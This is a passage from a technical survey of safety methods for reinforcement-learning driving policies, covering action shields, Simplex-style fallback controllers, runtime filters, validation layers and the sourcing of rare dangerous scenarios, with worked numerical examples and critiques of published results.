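*Action projection* sends the allowed action closest to the policy's output. In this example, that action is −4 m/s². The shield finds it by solving a small optimization problem at each step. The result also depends on the envelope. The barrier function derived earlier for car-following, with $\alpha = 1$ and no response time, allows any acceleration up to −1 m/s² at this gap, so projection would send −1 m/s².

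*Action masking* removes the unsafe options before the policy chooses. Let $\varphi(s,a)$ be 1 if the shield has verified action $a$ in state $s$ and 0 otherwise. The policy's probabilities $\pi$ then become

$$\pi_m(a \mid s) = \frac{\varphi(s,a)\,\pi(a \mid s)}{\sum_{a'} \varphi(s,a')\,\pi(a' \mid s)} .$$

Suppose the policy picks from +2, 0, −2, −4 and −8 m/s² with probabilities of 70%, 15%, 10%, 4% and 1%. The mask leaves only −4 and −8, and dividing their probabilities by the total of 5% gives 80% and 20%.

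Masking is harder when the policy can output any number in a range. Krasowski and colleagues rescale the full range to fit the allowed one. In the example, this would turn +2 into about −4.4. However, their method requires both ranges to have the same midpoint, so it does not cover this example, where the midpoints are −2.5 and −6.

| Method | Acceleration sent to the car |
|---|---|
| Replacement with full braking | −8 m/s² |
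| Replacement with a random safe action | Between −8 and −4 m/s², −6 on average |
| Projection | −4 m/s² |
| Masking a list of actions | −4 m/s² (80%) or −8 m/s² (20%) |
| Rescaling the range | −4.4 m/s², if the midpoints didn't have to match |

Shi, Smirnov and colleagues (2024), in *SECRM-2D*, restrict both acceleration and lane changes. They calculate the highest speed the car may have at the next step and still stop behind the car ahead:

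$$v_{\max} = -\frac{rd}{2} + \sqrt{\left(\frac{rd}{2}\right)^2 - 2d\left(\frac{rv}{2} - \frac{v_f^2}{2d_f} - g + \epsilon\right)}$$

Here $v$ and $v_f$ are the speeds of the rear and front cars, $d$ and $d_f$ their maximum braking, $g$ the gap, $r$ the reaction time and $\epsilon$ the distance that must remain once both have stopped. Subtracting the current speed and dividing by $r$ gives a cap on acceleration. With $r$ = 0.1 s, $\epsilon$ = 2 m, $d$ = 4 m/s², $d_f$ = 8 m/s² and both cars at 20 m/s, the cap is about +2 m/s² at a gap of 30 m, −2 at 28 m and −4 at 27 m. At a gap of 40 m, the policy's action of +2 m/s² would pass unchanged, mainly because this formula uses a reaction time of 0.1 s instead of 0.5 s.

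The lane-change rule applies the same reasoning to cars in the lane being entered. If a car in the left lane approaches from behind at 25 m/s, its driver takes one second to react and both cars can brake at 4 m/s², the shield blocks a move left unless that car is at least 55 m back. Shi and colleagues report no crashes in training or testing on a simulated motorway, while some earlier RL controllers crashed even though their rewards included safety.

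### Computing a shield from a model

Where no formula gives the allowed actions, engineers can compute them from a model of the traffic. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues, 2025) treats this problem as a game between the learner and its surroundings, with a finite number of states. In each state, the learner's action and the surroundings' response together determine the next state. A state is dangerous if, whatever the learner does, the surroundings can respond in a way that leads to a collision.

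A small driving example shows the calculation. A car travels at 0, 5, 10 or 15 m/s. Once a second it speeds up by 5 m/s, slows down by 5 m/s or holds its speed, then drives at the new speed for one second. The vehicle ahead may keep moving or stop dead. Gaps come in steps of 5 m, and a gap of zero is a collision. The algorithm works backwards from the collisions:

1. At 15 m/s with a gap of 10 m or less, the car can hit the vehicle ahead within a second even if it slows down. The same is true at 10 m/s with a gap of 5 m. The algorithm marks these states as dangerous.
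2. At 15 m/s with a gap of 15 m, slowing down could leave the car at 10 m/s with a gap of 5 m, which is already marked. The other two actions could cause a collision at once. The algorithm marks this state too.
3. At 15 m/s with a gap of 20 m, the car can slow to 10 m/s, then 5 m/s, then stop, with 5 m to spare. The algorithm finds no more dangerous states and ends.

The shield then allows an action only if no response can lead to a marked state or a collision. At 10 m/s with a gap of 30 m, it blocks speeding up, because the car could end up at 15 m/s with a gap of 15 m. At the same speed with a gap of 35 m, it allows speeding up.

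The running time grows in proportion to the size of the model, but the model grows very quickly as vehicles are added. A model of two vehicles has about 720,000 states if it covers gaps up to 100 m in steps of 0.5 m and speeds up to 30 m/s in steps of 0.5 m/s for each vehicle. A second nearby vehicle raises this to 8.6 billion and a third to about 100 trillion. Könighofer and colleagues say that current methods can handle billions of states. To stay within that limit, engineers leave out anything that doesn't affect safety, such as the destination, or treat one pair of vehicles at a time, as RSS does.

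### Certain and probabilistic guarantees

If the model is right, the shield in this example guarantees that the car never collides, whatever chance events occur. To guarantee this, the shield must treat every possible event as if it will happen. If the model allows for the brakes failing at any moment, no state in which the car is moving is safe.

A probabilistic shield uses a model of how likely each event is. For each action, it calculates the probability of reaching an unsafe state within a set number of steps if the car drives as safely as possible afterwards. It allows the action if that probability is at most a threshold $\varepsilon$. The number of steps must be finite because even a tiny risk, repeated indefinitely, makes reaching an unsafe state almost certain.

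The threshold limits the risk of each decision separately, so the risk over a whole journey can exceed it. In an example from Könighofer and colleagues, one action is harmless and the other has a 10% chance of failure. The specification permits a 10% chance of failure over four steps. The shield allows the risky action at the first step because choosing the harmless one from then on would meet the specification. It allows the risky action at each later step for the same reason. A policy that takes the risk all four times fails with probability $1 - 0.9^4$, or 34%.

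For a car making ten decisions a second, a risk threshold of one in a million per decision could permit a total risk of about 3.5% per hour. A stricter shield could count the risks already taken, but Könighofer and colleagues warn that such shields are hard to compute and tend to be conservative. They would block an action because of an earlier risk, even if that risk had caused no harm.

Allowing a little risk can help the learner. Könighofer and colleagues trained a simulated drone to deliver packages between buildings, with a 5% chance of the wind pushing it off course at each step. They tried shields with risk thresholds of 0, 3% and 5% over 20 steps. Lower thresholds produced fewer collisions, but the drone learned faster and earned higher rewards with the 3% and 5% shields than with no shield or with the zero-risk shield, under which it took a longer route.

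### Shielding from the start of training or afterwards

A shield used throughout training prevents collisions while the policy is still choosing almost at random. Könighofer and colleagues showed this in a second drone task, where another drone might try to collide with the learner. The shielded learner had no collisions and needed only a fraction of the unshielded learner's training time, because the shield handled the hardest part of the task. The unshielded learner eventually earned a similar reward.

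The shield also changes the policy's learning problem. An output of +2 makes the car accelerate on an open road but brake at a gap of 40 m. If the shield follows fixed rules, it acts as part of the environment, and Könighofer and colleagues point out that algorithms that would converge without the shield still converge with it.

If a shield is added only after training, the policy has no experience of this changed environment. Suppose it has learned to drive at 20 m/s with a gap of 30 m. An RSS shield would repeatedly widen the gap to 43.2 m while the policy acted to shorten it. The shield would also put the car in situations rarely encountered in training, such as recovering from hard braking in moving traffic, where the policy's choices may be poor.

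Training without a shield has advantages in a simulator, where crashes do no harm. The policy encounters states outside the envelope, which can help it generalize, and engineers can change the envelope without restarting the training. The drone tests, the benchmark and the highway study below don't compare this approach with shielding from the start, so they don't measure how much performance drops when the shield is added only after training. Engineers can reduce the mismatch between unshielded training and shielded driving by training the policy further with the shield on.

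### What the learner stores

RL algorithms learn from records of the state, the action, the reward and the next state. When a shield changes the action, engineers have to decide which action to record. Krasowski and colleagues compare four options. With projection, the example gives:

| Option | Action stored | Reward stored |
|---|---|---|
| Own action | +2 | The reward for what the car did |
| Own action with a penalty | +2 | The same reward minus a penalty |
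| Corrected action | −4 | The reward for what the car did |
| Both | +2 and −4 | With the penalty for +2, without it for −4 |

Storing the policy's own action accurately records that an output of +2 led to this result. But projection turns every output between −4 and +3 into −4, so they all lead to the same result and training does not favor −3 over +3. The policy can keep outputting acceleration indefinitely while the shield brakes.

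Penalizing the shield's corrections removes this indifference. If the penalty is 0.1 for each m/s² of correction, an output of +2 is penalized by 0.6 and an output of −3 by 0.1, so training moves the policy towards braking. Unlike a crash penalty, this one doesn't have to be enormous, because the shield protects the vehicle. Interventions are also far more common than crashes, so the learner gets plenty of examples. But if the penalty is too large, the policy may avoid any situation where the shield could intervene, for instance by never changing lanes in traffic.

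Storing the corrected action teaches the learner the value of braking, but not every algorithm can use this information properly. Soft actor-critic can learn from actions that another controller chose, whereas proximal policy optimization (PPO) assumes that its data come from the current policy. If that policy draws accelerations from a normal distribution with a mean of +2 and a standard deviation of 1, it would choose −4 or lower about once in a billion times. Recording −4 as the policy's own choice therefore gives PPO misleading data about how the policy behaves.

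Könighofer and colleagues recommend linking the reward to the shield's action, because otherwise the shield breaks the association between actions and rewards. But Krasowski and colleagues found that this helped learning with projection and hurt it with replacement, possibly because replacement moves the action further from what the policy would have chosen. They recommend using the penalty where possible, and the corrected action only for algorithms that can learn from other controllers' choices.

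### The pendulum and drone benchmark

Krasowski and colleagues tested these choices by having the learner keep a pendulum upright and stabilize a simulated drone that moves in a vertical plane under random disturbances. All the shields used the same kind of safe set, from which a verified controller can always keep the system safe.

The researchers used five algorithms: soft actor-critic, TD3 (a related method for continuous actions), a deep Q-network (DQN, which estimates the return of each action in a finite set), and continuous and discrete versions of PPO. They trained each configuration from ten random starting points, for 60,000 steps on the pendulum and 200,000 on the drone.

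No shielded learner broke the safety limits, but the unshielded learners still broke them after their performance had levelled off. On the drone task, random replacement earned more reward than projection or masking, averaged over the five algorithms and with the policy's own action stored. Adding a penalty for interventions gave the best results for both replacement and projection, and beat the average unshielded learner.

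The choice of what to record for training mattered a great deal for some combinations. On the pendulum task, continuous PPO with projection, trained on the corrected actions, learned a policy that needed correcting in 76% of steps. When it was trained with a penalty instead, the rate rounded to zero.

Krasowski and colleagues give two reasons for projection's weaker results. Projection sends the system to the edge of the allowed range, which often leaves a smaller range at the next step. Small numerical errors can also leave the optimization problem without a solution. They therefore advise against projection unless engineers already have a suitable barrier function or predictive controller.

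The advice to replace unsafe actions with random safe ones may not apply to cars. In a balancing task, the safe states surround the target, so almost any safe action also helps with the task. On a motorway, a random safe action might mean braking at 7 m/s² when 4 m/s² would be enough, which is uncomfortable and puts the vehicle behind at risk. Krasowski and colleagues cite one comparison in adaptive cruise control, where the agent learned slightly faster with masking than with projection. Their literature search found 47 papers with provable guarantees. Of these, 18 concern driving, and only two of those include physical tests, one of them on a small model car.

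### Results from highway driving

Yan, Cui and colleagues tested a shielded policy in the CARLA simulator in *Safe Reinforcement Learning of Autonomous Highway Driving* (2026). At each step, the policy chooses to speed up, slow down, hold its speed or change lanes. The shield checks whether each of four gaps, to the vehicles ahead and behind in both lanes, is safe. It then looks up the allowed actions in a table of the 16 possible results.

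Their system contains 11 DQNs. The first chooses from all four actions. If the shield rejects its choice, a network trained without that action chooses from the other three, and if necessary a third network chooses from the remaining two. If the shield rejects that choice as well, the car takes the only action left. The researchers also tested a simpler design that uses one network and takes the allowed action with the highest estimated return.

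The table gives the percentage of test episodes without a collision. In the "cut-in" columns, nearby vehicles sometimes force their way into the car's lane.

| Method | Two lanes | Merging | Exiting | Two lanes, cut-ins | Merging, cut-ins | Exiting, cut-ins |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DQN without a shield | 8.6 | 97.3 | 62.1 | 5.0 | 62.0 | 27.5 |
| DQN with a Lagrange multiplier | 96.9 | 57.1 | 40.0 | 37.9 | 48.7 | 64.2 |
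| One network with a shield | 100 | 100 | 99.7 | 38.0 | 89.7 | 66.6 |
| One network, shield and revised traffic model | 100 | 100 | 99.4 | 87.5 | 88.5 | 85.8 |
| Yan and colleagues' full method | 100 | 100 | 100 | 92.9 | 95.4 | 92.7 |

In ordinary traffic, even the simple shield prevented nearly all collisions. When other vehicles forced their way in, it avoided a collision in only 38% of episodes on the two-lane road. A revised traffic model, which among other changes can count a vehicle near the lane line as being in both lanes, raised this to 87.5%. The full method added only five more percentage points, so on this task the traffic model mattered much more than the extra networks. On a three-lane road, the full method had no collisions in ordinary traffic but a collision rate of 13.4% with forced cut-ins.

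During training on the two-lane road in ordinary traffic, the simple shield also cut the share of episodes ending in a collision from nearly all to almost none. The paper also reports that the full method had no collisions during training in any of the six settings, which is hard to reconcile with collisions in 5% to 7% of tests with cut-ins. The tests were easier than real motorway driving because the car's top speed was 10 m/s (22 mph) and the simulator gave it the exact positions and speeds of other vehicles. The merging and exiting results come from ten sets of 100 episodes, and even 1,000 episodes without a collision are consistent with a true collision rate of about one in 330.

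### How shields fail and what the logs reveal

A shield can run out of safe actions. Suppose a car is travelling at 20 m/s when a van doing 15 m/s cuts in 8 m ahead and brakes at 8 m/s². The van stops after 14 m, which leaves the car 22 m, but the car needs 25 m to stop even with full braking at the same rate. The shield then has to use a response chosen in advance, such as full braking, or hand over to a fallback controller. Engineers should log every step in which the shield finds no safe action and, for projection, every step in which the optimization fails.

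The width of the allowed range gives an earlier warning. With both cars at 20 m/s and no reaction delay, the rear car must brake at 4 m/s² or harder at a gap of 25 m, 5 m/s² at 15 m, and 6.7 m/s² at 5 m. If it can brake at no more than 8 m/s², the allowed range narrows from 4 m/s² at the 25 m gap to 1.3 m/s² at the 5 m gap.

A badly designed table of allowed actions can hide states in which no action is safe. In the table that Yan and colleagues use, the car must hold its speed when the vehicles ahead and behind are both too close and a lane change is unsafe. Suppose the car and the vehicle ahead are both travelling at 20 m/s, 40 m apart, and the vehicle ahead brakes to a stop at 8 m/s². A car that followed this rule would hit it after 3.25 seconds, still at full speed. A count of steps with no safe action would stay at zero, because the table always allows at least one action. Engineers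 therefore also need to log how often the gap ahead is shorter than required while the shield forbids braking.

If the traffic model is wrong, the shield can allow actions that lead to a crash, so the intervention rate can be low even when the vehicle is unsafe. To detect this, engineers can log how often other vehicles brake harder, drive faster or move sideways more quickly than the model assumes. They can also check, after each collision or near miss, whether the shield had allowed the preceding actions. If it had, the likely cause is an error in the model, the sensor data or the shield's code.

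A policy that relies on the shield may have a perfect safety record. Suppose the policy always requests +2 m/s² behind a car travelling at a steady speed, and the shield overrides it when necessary by braking at 4 m/s². The following car's acceleration must average zero over time, so the shield brakes a third of the time. Detecting this reliance requires both the intervention rate and the size of the corrections, because if the shield braked at 8 m/s² instead, the rate would fall from a third to a fifth but the ride would be worse.

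This dependence matters because shields can have faults. At ten decisions a second, a policy that needs correcting a third of the time outputs 12,000 unsafe actions an hour. If the shield misses one in 10,000, more than one gets through every hour on average. With the same shield, a policy that outputs one unsafe action an hour would get one through every 10,000 hours on average. Running the policy in simulation with the shield switched off shows how much of the safety comes from the policy.

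Shields can also stop the learner from exploring useful actions. Projection concentrates the learner's experience at the edge of the allowed range, and a fixed replacement makes it repeat the same response. If the shield can verify only a few actions, the learner may never try the best one. Logs should record how often the car tries each manoeuvre in each type of situation and how often the shield blocks it. If the policy almost never completes a lane change in dense traffic, a low reward there may be due to a lack of experience.

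An overcautious shield can leave the car obstructing traffic or unable to finish its journey. In the exiting task without forced cut-ins, the simple shield kept 99.7% of episodes free of collisions, but the car took its exit in only 42.3% of them. The full method raised the exit rate to 80.2%. Engineers can detect overcaution by logging the completion rate, the speed relative to surrounding traffic and the time spent waiting. They can then replay the blocked manoeuvres in simulation with less cautious assumptions. If the car completes most of them safely, the envelope is probably too strict. If the car still hesitates when the shield permits a manoeuvre, the policy needs more training.

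## Handing control to a fallback controller

A shield corrects one action at a time, so it helps little when the policy keeps choosing unsafe actions or when reaching safety takes several seconds, as it does when stopping on a hard shoulder. The car then needs a second controller that can drive it for a while, and a rule for when that controller takes over.

### The Simplex architecture

Computer scientist Lui Sha described the standard design, known as the Simplex architecture, in 2001. Crenshaw (2008), in a dissertation that Sha supervised, explains it as a way to combine two algorithms so that the system keeps the safety of one and gains the features of the other. It has three parts:

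- An *advanced controller* performs well, but nobody has verified it. In a self-driving car, this is the learned policy.
- A *baseline controller* is simple enough to verify and acts as the fallback.
- A *decision module* chooses which of the two controls the car.

The decision module has to switch while the baseline can still recover. Phan, Grosu and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Simplex Architecture*, define this precisely. Let $f(s,a)$ be the state that follows from taking action $a$ in state $s$, let $\beta(s)$ be the baseline's action and let $U$ be the set of unsafe states. The *recoverable region* $R$ is the largest set that satisfies

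$$s \in R \;\Rightarrow\; f(s,\beta(s)) \in R, \qquad R \cap U = \emptyset .$$

If the baseline takes over anywhere in $R$, the car stays in $R$ and never becomes unsafe. The decision module must therefore switch whenever the policy's action would take the car out of $R$ in the next time step. To ensure this, it can simulate that step, compute a reachable set for it, or keep a margin from the edge of $R$ larger than any change possible in one step.

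The recoverable region depends on what the baseline can do. A baseline that only brakes is easier to verify than one that can also swerve, but at motorway speeds it needs more room, so the decision module has to interrupt the policy earlier.

### When the switch has to happen

Suppose the car is closing on a stationary obstacle at speed $v$. The monitor takes $t_m$ seconds to detect the danger and order the switch, including any wait for its next check. The brakes take another $t_a$ seconds to respond. Until then the policy is still driving and may accelerate at up to $a$. By the RSS formula for a stationary front car, with $\tau = t_m + t_a$ as the response time and braking at $b$, the danger must arise at a distance of at least

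$$d_{\text{switch}} = v\tau + \tfrac{1}{2}a\tau^2 + \frac{(v+a\tau)^2}{2b} .$$

The same formula works for a vehicle ahead that holds its speed, with $v$ as the difference in speed. If that vehicle may brake, the decision module needs the full RSS formula.

Suppose a car is closing on an obstacle at 15 m/s, with a monitor delay of 0.4 s and an actuation delay of 0.2 s. In the worst case, it accelerates at 2 m/s² during both delays, then brakes at 6 m/s². It covers 9.4 m before the brakes respond and needs another 21.9 m to stop, so the required distance is 31.2 m. Ignoring the delays would give only 18.8 m. If the danger arises when the obstacle is 25 m away, the car hits it at almost 9 m/s, even though the monitor and the fallback both work as designed.

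The calculation must use the longest possible delay, which can be much longer than the typical one. *AutoAgent0* (2026) reports timings for a monitoring system in the CARLA simulator. The median times were 0.30 s to detect objects and 0.08 s to check a batch of trajectories, which together are close to the delay in the example. But 5% of detections took longer than 0.94 s, and 5% of checks took longer than 0.15 s. If both were that slow at once, the required distance would rise to 47 m. The software ran on shared computers, so times on a car's own hardware would differ.

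Filters that suppress false alarms also lengthen $t_m$. One monitor in the same study intervened only after three consecutive warnings. In a test with a pedestrian in the lane, there were fewer than three in a row, and the car hit the pedestrian.

### Stopping, pulling over and asking for help

Engineers call the fallback's options *minimal-risk manoeuvres* because they are meant to leave the car in the safest state it can still reach, but each option can itself cause a crash.

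Braking in lane is the quickest fallback and needs the least information, mainly a view of the road ahead, but it can leave the car stationary in moving traffic. A driver approaching at 30 m/s who reacts in one second and brakes at 6 m/s² needs 105 m to stop. If a bend hides the stopped car until the driver is 80 m away, they hit it at about 17 m/s. Stopping in a tunnel, on a level crossing or in front of an ambulance creates other dangers.

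Pulling over gets the car out of traffic but requires much more driving. A car travelling at 25 m/s covers about 300 m if it makes two four-second lane changes and then brakes at 3 m/s². Throughout, it needs working side sensors and must give way to cyclists and faster traffic, which makes the baseline much harder to verify. Pulling over is also wrong after some collisions. In San Francisco in October 2023, another car threw a pedestrian into the path of a Cruise robotaxi. The robotaxi hit her and stopped, then tried to pull over and dragged her about 6 m.

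A remote assistant is a person who looks at the car's camera images and answers a question or suggests a route. If an answer takes ten seconds, a car travelling at 15 m/s covers 150 m before receiving it, so the assistant can't handle an emergency. Assistance works better once the car has stopped, for example behind a lorry that may be parked. The connection can still fail, and the assistant can misjudge the scene. If a power cut turns off the traffic lights across a district, many cars may request help at once and block junctions while they wait.

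The right fallback maneuver depends on what has failed. If the policy behaves erratically but the sensors work, the car can usually pull over. If a side sensor has failed, braking in lane may be safer. The decision module needs a separate switching condition for each maneuver, and the car has to keep an emergency stop available while it attempts a more complicated one.

### Returning control to the policy

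In traditional Simplex designs, the baseline stays in control permanently after a switch, so a car would end its journey the first time the baseline took over. But returning control to the policy too readily causes rapid switching. The baseline brakes until the car is just inside the permitted region, the policy takes over and accelerates, and the next check returns control to the baseline a tenth of a second later.

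Phan and colleagues propose two conditions for returning control to the policy. The decision module can wait until the car is well away from the switching boundary, or it can simulate the policy for a set number of steps and return control only if the policy would not trigger another switch. Both conditions are stricter than the one for staying with the policy, and this strictness prevents most rapid switching. The exact distance and number of steps made little difference in their experiments. The simulation is more useful when the policy would drive straight back to the boundary, but it depends on an accurate forecast of the traffic.

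They also retrain the policy while the baseline is driving. The policy keeps proposing actions that the car doesn't carry out, and training penalizes those that would have taken the car out of the recoverable region. They tested the penalty on an inverted pendulum, training policies for a million steps and evaluating each from 1,000 starting positions. Policies trained with the penalty never proposed an unrecoverable action, while those trained on the baseline's substitute actions proposed one in every test run. For a car on public roads, though, retraining would produce a policy that nobody had tested before it took over.

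A sudden change of controller can also jolt the car. *Dynamic-Weighted Simplex Strategy for Learning Enabled Cyber Physical Systems* (2019) replaces the switch with a weighted mixture of the two controllers' commands. This gives a smoother ride but weakens the guarantee, which depends on the baseline having full control. If the policy steers left around an obstacle and the baseline steers right, an equal mixture sends the car straight into it.

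### A runtime filter on a fixed policy

Several experiments from 2026 show both the benefits and the drawbacks of supervision. *From Cumulative Constraints to Adaptive Runtime Safety Control for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning* (Tomashevskiy, 2026) adds a filter to a trained DQN without changing the network, and tests it on simulated motorway, merging, junction and racetrack driving with four levels of change in the traffic. When the filter rejects an action, it substitutes the action with the lowest predicted risk from being close to other vehicles.

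The filter starts with a total risk budget for the episode. At each step, it allows an action only if the action's estimated cost is at most

$$\tau_t = \frac{\text{remaining budget}}{\text{remaining steps}} \times g ,$$

where $g$ is at most 1 and falls when traffic is dense or changing quickly. The paper describes the limit as tightening when the budget runs down, but this can't happen while the filter works. With a budget of 10 for 100 steps, the first limit is 0.1. If the first action costs the full 0.1, the remaining 9.9 over 99 steps gives 0.1 again, and if it costs less, the limit rises. The budget can tighten the limit only after an action has exceeded it, for instance because no acceptable substitute existed. Otherwise any tightening comes from $g$.

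The average collision rate fell from 8.2% to 0.7%, but in merging with the most changeable traffic it fell only from 2.5% to 2.0%. For the filtered policy in two of the merging tests, the tables list identical figures for collision rate and proximity risk. These are different measures, so this is probably an error. Tomashevskiy reports no intervention rate, journey time, comfort or progress, so the results don't show how much the filter reduced driving performance.

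### A semantic switch that never fired

A distance-based filter can't detect that a car is about to turn the wrong way. In *Causal Scene Narration with Runtime Safety Supervision for Vision-Language-Action Driving*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built a Simplex switch for this kind of mistake. Their advanced controller was LMDrive, a model that plans a path from sensor data and written instructions. The baseline was a cautious rule-based driver with access to the simulator's map and true vehicle positions.

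The decision module checks two rules. Before a turn, the planned path must point at least 20 degrees in the instructed direction. If the model applies the throttle, the car must start moving within 1.5 seconds. After a violation, the baseline drives for at least one second and keeps control until the car satisfies both rules again.

Li and colleagues tested several versions on 16 CARLA routes, five times each. One version received more detailed text about how nearby hazards affected the planned manoeuvre. Another braked whenever time to collision fell below two seconds. The driving score combines route completion with penalties for infractions. A higher infraction score means fewer or less serious infractions.

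| Version | Driving score | Route completed | Infraction score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned model | 32.5 | 44.9% | 0.754 |
| With time-to-collision braking | 22.0 | 33.7% | 0.658 |
| With detailed text | 40.5 | 51.9% | 0.789 |
| With detailed text and the semantic switch | 35.7 | 48.6% | 0.754 |

Time-to-collision braking made both progress and safety worse. False alarms made the car stop and restart until the simulator declared it blocked.

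The semantic switch never fired in the 96 logged runs. The researchers attribute its lower score to a permanent limit on steering and throttle in the same software, which cut evasive manoeuvres short. Their explanation is plausible, but the 95% confidence intervals for the two scores overlap slightly, so the size of the difference is uncertain. The cars completed only about half of each route, which suggests that the rules didn't cover the most important failures. For example, a car that stops and never applies the throttle doesn't violate the second rule.

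### Recovery by a slower reasoning model

A fallback that only brakes can avoid a collision but leave the car stuck. *AutoAgent0* adds a vision–language model to find a way to continue. If a rule-based verifier rejects all of the policy's trajectories, the language model chooses from 15 manoeuvres, such as creeping forward, reversing or passing an obstacle on the left. Conventional software turns the choice into trajectories, which the verifier also checks. If it rejects them, the language model can use its feedback to try another manoeuvre, and the car brakes if nothing passes.

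The researchers tested the system on Fail2Drive, a set of CARLA routes with unusual hazards, and added one component at a time:

| Version | Collisions per route | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Policy alone | 0.445 | 63.4% |
| With trajectory checks and braking | 0.095 | 60.0% |
| With a corrected object list as well | 0.050 | 74.0% |
| With recovery manoeuvres as well | 0.145 | 83.4% |
| Full system with the simulator's true scene data | 0.110 | 90.3% |

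Checking alone prevented almost four-fifths of the collisions but slightly reduced the success rate, because some cars stopped and never finished their routes. Recovery manoeuvres raised the success rate by more than nine percentage points but nearly tripled the collision rate compared with braking. An engineer who looked only at the success rate would miss the increase in collisions.

The interventions would also make the ride less comfortable for passengers. On NavSafe-∞, a second benchmark with photorealistic scenes, the full system raised the same policy's success rate from 48.8% to 63.6% but lowered its comfort score from 93.4 to 76.0.

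The system's largest hidden drawback is its response time, because the simulator paused while it waited for recovery decisions. In a separate timing test, the default language model, Claude Opus 5, took a median of 4.7 seconds to respond, long enough for a car to travel 70 m at 15 m/s. In a sample of 12 routes, the system made an average of five recovery requests per route, with a median wait of 4.2 seconds each. This adds roughly 20 seconds of waiting to a route that typically lasts about 40 seconds in simulated time. The reported safety gains therefore don't show that the model could handle an emergency on a real road. It would be more useful after a simpler controller had already stopped the car.

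In the study's comparison with other monitors, adding RSS braking to the policy lowered the success rate from 63.8% to 55.6% but raised the overall driving score. This result doesn't show how RSS performs with full authority, because the software carried out an RSS command only if a separate scoring formula rated it above the policy's plan. In one test with animals crossing the road, RSS issued a braking command, but the policy's plan scored higher and the car collided. In a Simplex design, the decision module overrides the policy whatever score its plan receives.

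### Why the checker can miss the same pedestrian

The true scene data raised the success rate by another seven points because even a correct check fails if its inputs are wrong. Suppose a car is travelling at 12 m/s towards a pedestrian 30 m ahead. With the delays and braking used above, the decision module must order a stop by the time the pedestrian is 22 m away. But the perception software has missed the pedestrian and lists a van parked 60 m ahead as the nearest object, so the module does not order the stop in time.

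The policy plans to continue at 12 m/s because the list shows a clear road. The checker calculates the distance from that plan to every object on the list and finds that the van is far enough away. It therefore approves the plan at 30 m, at 22 m and at every later step until the car hits the pedestrian. Even a perfectly verified baseline controller wouldn't prevent the collision, because nothing triggers the switch to it.

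The checker can catch the omission only if it has other evidence that the pedestrian is there. It might compare the object list with raw laser-scanner returns and stop the car for any solid object in its path, even one it can't identify. *AutoAgent0* includes an optional check of this kind, which looks for groups of laser returns that don't match any detected object and passes them to the language model to examine. The safety case still has to account for the possibility that a laser scanner and a camera fail together.

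Its other results don't isolate the benefit of separate perception. The system raised the success rate of one policy, UniAD, by 37 percentage points, but that of another, BridgeDrive, by only 5.3. The system's object detector is adapted from BridgeDrive's, so shared errors could explain part of the difference. But BridgeDrive also had less room to improve, because it already succeeded on 85% of routes.

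### Waymo's validation layer

Waymo, which operates robotaxis, describes a separate checking layer in *Demonstrably Safe AI for Autonomous Driving* (2025). This software runs in the car and verifies the trajectories that Waymo's generative driving model produces. The company also trains its driving software in closed-loop simulation, where the software's actions affect what happens next.

Waymo (2026) added in August that the layer is itself based on AI and checks every proposed trajectory against physical limits and traffic law. It named reinforcement learning among the techniques used. This differs from the classic Simplex design, where engineers can trust the baseline and the decision module because both are simple enough to verify. Engineers need separate evidence that a learned checker rejects dangerous trajectories, unless simpler rules make the final decision.

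Srikanth Thirumalai, Waymo's vice president of onboard software, argued for this approach in Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026), saying that even the best AI models hallucinate and that relying on a single end-to-end model introduces risks. The argument also serves Waymo commercially, because it is directed at competitors who increasingly rely on such models.

Separate checking software can still rely on the same perception as the driving model. A forum thread, *AI driver learns in simulated environments*, reproduces a passage from Waymo about the World Decoder, a component that generates trajectories for the car and also produces signals for validating them. If the validation layer relied only on those signals, it could miss a pedestrian that the driving model also missed. This is an inference, since the layer may also use other sensor data. Waymo or an outside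 evaluator could test it by removing a pedestrian from the World Decoder's inputs in simulation and recording whether the layer still rejected the trajectory.

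## Getting rare dangerous situations into training

Shields and fallback controllers catch a policy's mistakes, but a policy that makes fewer mistakes interrupts the journey less often and relies less on a checker that may miss the same hazards. The policy needs practice with cut-ins, hidden pedestrians and sudden braking, which are rare in ordinary traffic, so engineers find or create these situations and add them to the training. They also have to check that the policy can learn something from each case and that it doesn't start to treat every nearby car as a threat.

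### Where the dangerous cases come from

Recordings from real cars are the most realistic source of dangerous situations. Software searches a fleet's logs for moments that rate as dangerous on a chosen measure and saves the seconds around each one. *Simulating the Unseen* (2025) includes among these measures time to collision, counts of conflicts and post-encroachment time, which is the time between one road user leaving a spot and another arriving there. If a cyclist clears a crossing point 0.8 seconds before a car reaches it, post-encroachment time registers a near miss that time to collision would not, because at their current speeds the two would never touch.

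If 1,000 cars each drive ten hours a day and the search flags one moment per 100 hours of driving, it produces 100 candidates a day. Logs record events that happened, so checking realism mainly means comparing each candidate with the raw video to remove sensor errors, such as a detected car that wasn't there. If nine in ten candidates are false alarms, ten useful cases remain each day.

Log mining favors the dangers that the recording fleet happened to meet. A cautious fleet that never merges into tight gaps records few tight merges. *Test case sampling optimization for safety validation of automated driving systems* (Qian, Xu and colleagues, 2026) addresses the related problem of selecting test cases from a very large collection of naturalistic driving so that they match real driving and also cover high-risk corner cases. In a training set these aims conflict, since every extra corner case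 makes the set less like ordinary driving.

Engineers can create several training cases from one recording by altering it. Suppose the learner is driving at 20 m/s and a car doing 15 m/s cuts in 25 m ahead. The gap closes at 5 m/s, so the time to collision is five seconds. Delaying the lane change by two seconds reduces the gap to 15 m and the time to collision to three seconds, and delaying it by four reduces them to 5 m and one second. Engineers can check that the new cases are realistic by testing whether tyres could produce the new path and whether human drivers ever leave such gaps. The main bias is that the rest of the traffic continues as recorded. If the learner brakes for the cut-in, the recorded car behind may hit it, and training then wrongly penalizes braking.

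Engineers can automate the search for harmful changes by training a second program, the attacker, to control one or more nearby vehicles and make the learner fail. Researchers at the Harbin Institute of Technology trained background vehicles this way against a driving model they treated as a black box. Engineers can check whether an attack is realistic by estimating its probability under a model of human driving. The cases an attacker produces cluster around the learner's current weaknesses and the few tactics the attacker has found.

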